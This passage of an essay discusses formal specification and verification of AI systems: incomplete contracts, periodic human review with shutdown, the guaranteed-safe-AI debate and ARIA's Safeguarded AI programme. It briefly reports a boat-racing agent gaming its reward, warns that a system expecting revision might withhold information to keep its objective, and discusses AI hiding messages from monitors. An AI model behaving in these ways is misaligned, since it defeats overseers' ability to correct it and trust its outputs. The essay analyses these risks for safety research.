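Economists and lawyers have long studied contracts that don't cover every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. Although the contract looks complete, the parties presumably did not mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

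People leave contracts incomplete because they can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, and a court can't always establish what happened. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose, expecting to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI objectives face much the same problems, so errors in those objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language models, since a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

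Incomplete contracts work fairly well because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. This is a sensible aim, but a proof covers only the terms in the specification at the time of the proof.

A verifier could prove that a system stops and asks whenever its specification doesn't cover the situation. That would not help the farmer, because his contract does cover the hurricane and requires him to deliver. OpenAI had a similar problem when it rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race, which the rules also covered and rewarded.

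The remaining option is to revise the specification as problems appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this with a person who reviews the system at regular intervals and may change its objective or switch it off. If the system can do unlimited damage between reviews, the best policy is to switch it off at once. Combining reviews with the rule that unmentioned goods stay constant gives a much better result. At each review, the person lets the system adjust only two goods, the one they most want more of and the one they would miss least.

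In the care home, those are the goods with the fewest and the most hours:

| Review | The system may adjust | Nursing | Meals | Conversation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4.65 |
| 1 | Nursing and conversation | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5.00 |
| 2 | Meals and conversation | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.16 |
| 3 | Nursing and meals | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 5.19 |

The plan approaches three hours of each of the three goods, although no single objective included them all. This is a practical version of the openness that Spizzirri asks for. AI theorem provers should make it easier to verify each new specification before it takes effect.

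Reviews depend on a resident who notices what is missing and can say so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system that expects a revision might withhold information to keep its current objective. A resident with dementia may also be unable to explain what has changed. The proof can cover the rules for the reviews, but not whether the reviewer's answers are right.

### Leaving people out of the specification

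One researcher who specialises in large verification projects has questioned whether specifications should centre on people. Engineers dread specifying old, complicated software that nobody designed to be understood, and human beings are an extreme case of the same problem. A complicated specification also complicates the program and the proof, because every pair of requirements may interact, and the care robot's 39 rules form 741 pairs.

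One suggestion comes from verifying computers. A programming language such as C is hard to define precisely. But if engineers prove a theorem about the finished machine, including its hardware and the C compiler, the definition of C becomes a step inside the proof. An error in that definition will either block the proof or not matter, so nobody has to trust the definition. An AI system might likewise build its own detailed models of people in pursuit of a simpler goal, and prove that those models serve the goal.

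This works for C because engineers can state what they want from the finished machine without mentioning C. For human values, the same approach requires a goal that is simple to state, doesn't refer to people, and still guarantees that they are well off. He admits that we may not be smart enough to find one. Without such a goal, removing people from the specification would repeat the care home's mistake on a larger scale.

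### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, a critic of the proposals by Tegmark, Omohundro and Dalrymple argued that formal proof will fail against the dangers that matter most, because those are the hardest to model. Nearly all of them involve an AI system interacting with people in complicated surroundings. The critic pointed out that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, even though lives are at stake and companies have spent millions. Missions to Mars have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so a perfect proof about the software would not address the other four fifths.

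The critic still expected formal methods to make cars and power stations safer. Hatfield-Dodds, too, objects mainly to exaggerated claims about formal methods. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, since its designers have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or would not occur.

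Threat modelling also relies on beliefs about the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues can give their usual reply that their own assumptions are at least explicit. Stating assumptions explicitly makes errors easier to find, but it helps less with omissions. The care home's specification doesn't mention conversation, so it contains no claim about conversation to dispute. Still, a regulator who reads "nursing and meals" is more likely to notice the gap than one who has only the weights of a neural network.

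The critics object that no model is exact and that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. Ammann replies that an over-approximation needs neither. She also points out that many details don't matter. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people, though the approximation had no proven limit on its error.

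She applies the same idea to viruses. Biologists could check whether any of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, rather than simulate a whole body, and refuse to make the virus if one can. This rule would also exclude some useful gene therapies, and it covers only harms that depend on entering cells that way.

Readers of her article asked how anyone could do this for human psychology. One comment drew a partial answer from her proposal for stopping an AI system from hiding messages in its output. If the system must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys just one bit of information. The model of the human mind would then consist of a single assumption, that nobody can be harmed by receiving fewer than N bits.

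That is a pure case of over-approximation, but nobody knows a safe value of N, and it may be zero. Even a single bit can reveal to a man whether he has a tumour. When a question has one correct answer, limiting the system's choices does not make that answer harmless, and most questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer.

Ammann herself doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also doesn't recommend it for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out over a large group. She thinks it fits electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. These limits exclude much of what a proof about human values would have to cover.

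A comment under the article, evidently by Hatfield-Dodds, takes up this point. He complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He calls the programme "vaporware" and would like to see a demonstration. He adds that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if anybody believed the guarantee.

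His complaint about the two domains seems fair to me, but his complaint about monitoring doesn't, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that the monitor checks. Ammann's best answer to the first complaint is that verified infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do, even if nobody could prove anything about the system itself. Another comment, evidently by Omohundro, repeats his warning that powerful AI will find the flaws in systems that have no proof of safety. If he is right, we urgently need proofs, but that doesn't mean they are available.

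The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. The critic expected AI to help find proofs, which it has, but doubted that it would soon help with models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest improvements to a specification and generate surprising examples of what it allows. This could be very useful for finding omissions. If an assistant showed the care home's manager a typical week under the proposed rules, she might notice that nobody spoke to the residents, even though she had never thought to list conversation as a requirement.

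### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a program that checks the proof before allowing an action.

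ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for this work, but in November 2025 it stopped the selection and decided to broaden the mathematical tools that general-purpose models could use. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that these models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

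By May 2026 Ammann was the director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, she reports that 18 million pounds meant for machine learning went to the tools instead. She repeats the point about faster progress and adds a political reason, that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the time available. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

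The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in November was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American military programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board, but the proofs took an enormous amount of work. AI could greatly reduce that work.

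A proof about a firewall also needs hardly any model of people. It can allow for any message an attacker might send, and the firewall remains useful because its specification concerns only which messages get through. In contrast, the chatbot could not answer the man who asked about paracetamol once its proof had to allow for every possible reaction. The firewall's proof would still not cover an employee who sold the password.

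ARIA's stated reasons for the change do not include a failed attempt to model people, so the change is not evidence that modelling them is impossible. A verified firewall would not show that people can be modelled, either. Cybersecurity fits Ammann's view of where the method works best, but she hopes to move later to fields that involve people more directly, including medical devices, hospital triage and clinical trial planning. She suggests that for some scientific models, it may be better to check consistency than correctness.

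The programme still includes work on human preferences. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the money goes to helping people write and examine them. Among other things, the programme wants tools that help people express goals they have never stated, and ways for groups to discuss which risks they accept. It is also interested in mathematical bargaining rules that can combine people's preferences when information about those preferences is incomplete.

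These projects treat the specification as something people decide together, so they don't need a complete model of what people want. The care home could use such a process to ask its residents what the rules should protect, and a resident might mention conversation.
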